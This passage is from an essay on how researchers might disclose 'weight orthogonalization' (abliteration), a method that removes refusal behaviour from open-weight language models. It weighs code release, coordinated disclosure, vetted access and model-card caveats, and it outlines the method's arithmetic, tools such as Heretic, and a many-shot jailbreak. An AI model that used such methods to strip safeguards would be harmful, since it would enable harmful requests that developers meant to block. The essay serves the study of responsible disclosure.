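Researchers have several options between silence and publishing everything. These are rough judgements of what each would have done for weight orthogonalization in 2024:

| Option | Likely effect on the spread | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method with code | Hobbyists had edited models within ten days | The code gives them a working start |
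| Publish the method without code | A short delay for programmers, longer for beginners | Others find it harder to check the result |
| Notify developers first | Very little, because no fix was available | Publication comes later |
| Share it only with vetted researchers | Delay until a leak or rediscovery | Far fewer people test the claims |

Leaving out the code would have protected little here. The calculation needs two averages and one subtraction for each matrix, and a knowledgeable programmer could write it from the description. wassname rewrote the demo for a different library anyway. Withholding the code would have affected beginners more, because the chain that led to Labonne's tutorial began with the researchers' notebook. Someone would probably have written a replacement, but it might have taken weeks.

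Withholding works better when the missing part is expensive to recreate. When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, and it released larger ones in stages until November. Two graduate students published a replication of the largest version in August. Withholding even an expensive model thus delayed replication by only about six months. Withholding the formula for weight orthogonalization would have delayed it far less.

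Secrecy also makes a claim harder to check, as happened with the handwritten poems that Bisconti and colleagues withheld. Anyone could check the refusal post from the first day. One reader measured perplexity almost immediately, and others tried models the team hadn't tested. Much of what is now known about the method's limits comes from people who could run it.

A compromise would be to publish the finding and the experiment code, but no code that saves an altered model. The scientific claim depends on what happens when the direction is removed or added at run time, and readers can test that without producing a file to share. In this case, making the edit permanent took so little extra work that the compromise would have caused little delay. It might be the best choice for a method whose edits are harder to make permanent.

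### Advance notice when nobody can patch

Computer security's standard answer to this kind of problem is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, it normally waits another 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it. The deadline matters because a maker might otherwise do nothing. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that public disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

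Warning developers before publication can work for hosted models. In April 2024, the same month as the refusal post, Anthropic published an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. It had briefed other developers beforehand and added protections to its own systems. One protection cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in a test. Anthropic could change the service for everyone at once, so customers didn't have to install anything.

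The comparison with software vulnerability disclosure fails for weight orthogonalization because a developer can't patch models that people have already downloaded and could protect only its next one. A 90-day deadline starting on 27 April 2024, the date of the post, would have ended on 26 July, three days after Meta released Llama 3.1. Meta might have had time to respond, but no proven defence existed. Abu Shairah and colleagues published theirs in 2025, and Decoy Direction Optimization came more than two years after the post.

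The case for giving developers advance notice is stronger now that some defences exist. A researcher who finds a new attack could give developers time to test it against unreleased models, and could delay publication if a major release is close. Many developers may need the same warning, since one method can work on models from several companies. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 that shared centres pass reports of AI flaws to every developer affected. Such a system wouldn't protect older models, but those become less dangerous relative to what else is available.

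### Vetted readers and biology's rules

Biologists have dealt for longer with knowledge whose dangers can't be fixed with a software patch. By 2011, two teams had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details and that only approved researchers receive them, but there was no working system for sharing them selectively. In March 2012, the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers and further information, and both papers appeared in full that year.

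The US government also introduced rules in 2012 under which funders and institutions review certain experiments on dangerous pathogens before the question of publication comes up. It broadened the rules in 2024, and an executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement. Early review is the most useful idea to borrow, because researchers can still change the project then. In alignment research, a mentor or a program could ask at the start what the team will do if an interpretability project turns into an attack. Nanda's project, for example, began as a study of how refusal works, and the jailbreak came out of a fallback idea.

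Other parts of biology's system depend on conditions that AI lacks. A person with a paper on a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous DNA. Someone with the refusal paper needs only a computer and files that are free to download. Funders and universities also have little influence over a hobbyist, and Weidmann needed no one's approval to release Heretic.

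Vetting readers works poorly for a secret as short as this formula. If 50 approved researchers each had an independent 2% chance of passing it on, the chance that it stayed secret would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Vetting is more practical for things that are large or hard to recreate. Qi and colleagues published their method but shared their harmful test requests only with researchers who had a verified affiliation. The same arrangement could cover the altered weights of a very capable model, which other researchers may need for testing but most readers of a paper do not need.

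A review can also go out of date. A method that seemed harmless with the chat models of 2024 can be riskier with a model like GLM-5.3. Biology has a similar problem when cheaper DNA synthesis makes an old paper easier to use. Authors can't withdraw the method by then, but they can apply stricter standards to improved versions.

### What conferences, servers and laboratories require

NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the refusal paper, asks authors in its checklist about possible harm to society and suggests remedies such as restricting access to models and publishing defences along with attacks. For its 2025 meeting, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, began requiring an ethics discussion and a statement about sharing code and data. Authors there must explain how they handled a vulnerability and, by default, enable others to check the work.

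These rules come too late for a method that appears first on a forum. NeurIPS announced its decisions in September 2024, five months after the post and four months after FailSpy's first model. Preprint servers could act sooner. bioRxiv, the main one for biology, screens submissions for biosecurity risks, while arXiv mainly checks that papers are on topic and of scholarly interest. Even a strict screen at arXiv wouldn't have stopped the original post, because LessWrong has no such screen.

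Companies can review work before any outsider sees it, but they may have other motives for holding it back. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, largely to protect its competitive position. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind still published research on security flaws after giving the affected companies a chance to fix them. None of these arrangements applies to independent researchers or tool developers, who did most of the packaging in this case.

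### Keeping the caveats attached

Authors have more control over how they describe a method than over who uses it. The abstract is an obvious place to start, since many readers see nothing else. The abstract of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gives the scope of the tests, "13 popular open-source chat models up to 72B parameters in size", but doesn't mention that TruthfulQA scores fell in all thirteen. One clause could have added that, and NeurIPS already asks authors in its checklist to state important limitations in the abstract or introduction.

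The evidence that this would help is mixed. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared health research with the press releases and news stories about it. When a press release overstated a correlation as a cause, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. This suggests people who retell a result stay close to the short version they are given, though journalists who rely on exaggerated releases may differ in other ways. But in a randomised trial published the same year, Amélie Yavchitz and colleagues found that adding a limitations section to the abstracts of medical reviews didn't measurably change readers' confidence in the results. A specific negative result, such as the fall on TruthfulQA, may be harder to ignore than a general section on limitations, but neither study tested that.

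A caveat can spread further in a tool's output than in a paper. When a user uploads a model from Heretic, the program writes a model card with the settings, the number of refusals and the KL divergence. The card could also list what nobody has tested, such as long calculations or truthfulness, and that warning would stay unless the user deleted it. Software warnings vary greatly in effect, however. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found in 2013 that people dismissed 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, which took more steps to dismiss.

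A warning in a model card may still be lost when the model is copied, because redistributors write their own cards. GGUF files can store a description alongside the weights, so a tool could put the warning there and conversion software could preserve it. Users would see it only if programs such as Ollama displayed it.

Hugging Face could require a field for known limitations. The Association for Computational Linguistics rejects papers that lack a limitations section. On Hugging Face the section is optional, and fewer than a fifth of cards had one in the two large counts. A requirement would fill the field, but uploaders could just write "none known". Laufer and colleagues found that even licences often change between an original model and its derivatives. A better design would automatically show the original model's warnings on every derivative's page, using the link between the models.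 No published experiment seems to have compared the two designs.

The site also lets uploaders require users to accept conditions before downloading. Stokel-Walker describes an edited GLM-5.3 that has such a gate and, according to its maker, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. The screen that lists the conditions could also show the model's scores on ordinary tasks before and after the edit.

Choosing a better name would probably have helped less. The method was originally called "weight orthogonalization", but hobbyists soon replaced that with "abliteration", which was easier to search for. A more memorable original name might have helped preserve credit for the method, but not necessarily the caveats about its limits. According to 商傳媒, the company Abliteration still uses the word "orthogonalization" for its process while claiming that the edit preserves the original model's reasoning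 and coding ability.

Corrections work best early and in the place where people see the claim. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. Reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most reposts came before the note. Arditi and colleagues added a link to their paper at the top of the forum post on 18 June 2024, the day after the paper went online. Readers of Labonne's tutorial, published on 13 June, wouldn't see the link unless they followed its citation to the post. A short comment under the tutorial, giving the TruthfulQA result and the number of models tested, would have reached them directly.
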